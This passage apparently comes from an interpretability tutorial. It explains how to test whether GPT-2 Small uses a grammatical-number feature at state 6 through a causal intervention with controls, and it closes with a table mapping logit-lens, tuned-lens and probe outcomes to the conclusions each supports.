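If the probe for grammatical number passes these tests, we can check whether GPT-2 Small uses the number information it detects. The model should prefer " are" to " is" after "The keys on the table". We compute the average difference between plural and singular states on the training nouns, subtract it from state 6 at " keys", and run the remaining layers. We then measure how far the logit of " are" falls relative to that of " is" at " table".

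The test needs words between the noun and the verb. If the verb came directly after " keys", the residual stream could carry the change straight to the output and lower the logit of " are". Here the model predicts the verb at " table", so the subtraction can affect the prediction only if later attention heads read the change from " keys".

We should include only prompts where the unaltered model prefers " are", and compare the result with the effects of adding a random direction of the same length and of making the same change at another position. Lee and colleagues used similar controls in GLM-5.2. When they added the Jacobian lens direction for "cat" to patches showing a dog, the model ranked "cat" ahead of "dog" in at least 22 of 24 cases. Adding a random direction or the unembedding row for "cat" had this effect at most once each, and adding the "cat" direction to the words of the question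 never did. In the Qwen3 models, the same intervention changed at most one answer in twelve, although these models also named the animals correctly.

### Which conclusion does each result support?

In this table, a result is "positive" if it is clearly better than the relevant baselines on texts not used to choose the layer or train the probe.

| Result at state 6 | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
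| Logit lens positive for the next word | The next word is readable in the vocabulary at the positions where the lens is right. |
| Logit lens negative, tuned lens positive | The state contains information that predicts the next word, but the model may not have formed the prediction yet. |
| Lens positive, probe negative for the same word | The word is readable in the vocabulary. The probe probably had too few examples or an unsuitable form. |
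| Lens negative, probe positive | The information is linearly recoverable, but the output step doesn't turn it into a top-ranked word. |
| Lens and probe both negative | These decoders found nothing. The information may still be there in another form. |
| Current-word probe positive, and equally good in a random network | The state identifies the word, but this may be due to the architecture alone. |
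| Number probe positive on familiar nouns, negative on new ones | The probe recognizes words. There is no evidence of a general plural feature. |
| Number probe positive on new nouns, but no better than at the embedding | The layers preserve a feature that the embedding already had. |
| Number probe positive on nouns like " aircraft" | The state contains grammatical information from the context. |
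| Number probe positive on new nouns, current-word probes and both lenses negative | "Only the grammatical form" is the best description so far, but a stronger decoder could overturn it. |
| Number probe positive, intervention changes the verb more than the controls do | The model can use this information from state 6 to choose the verb. |
| Number probe positive, intervention has no effect | The information is recoverable, but there is no evidence that the model uses it from this state. |
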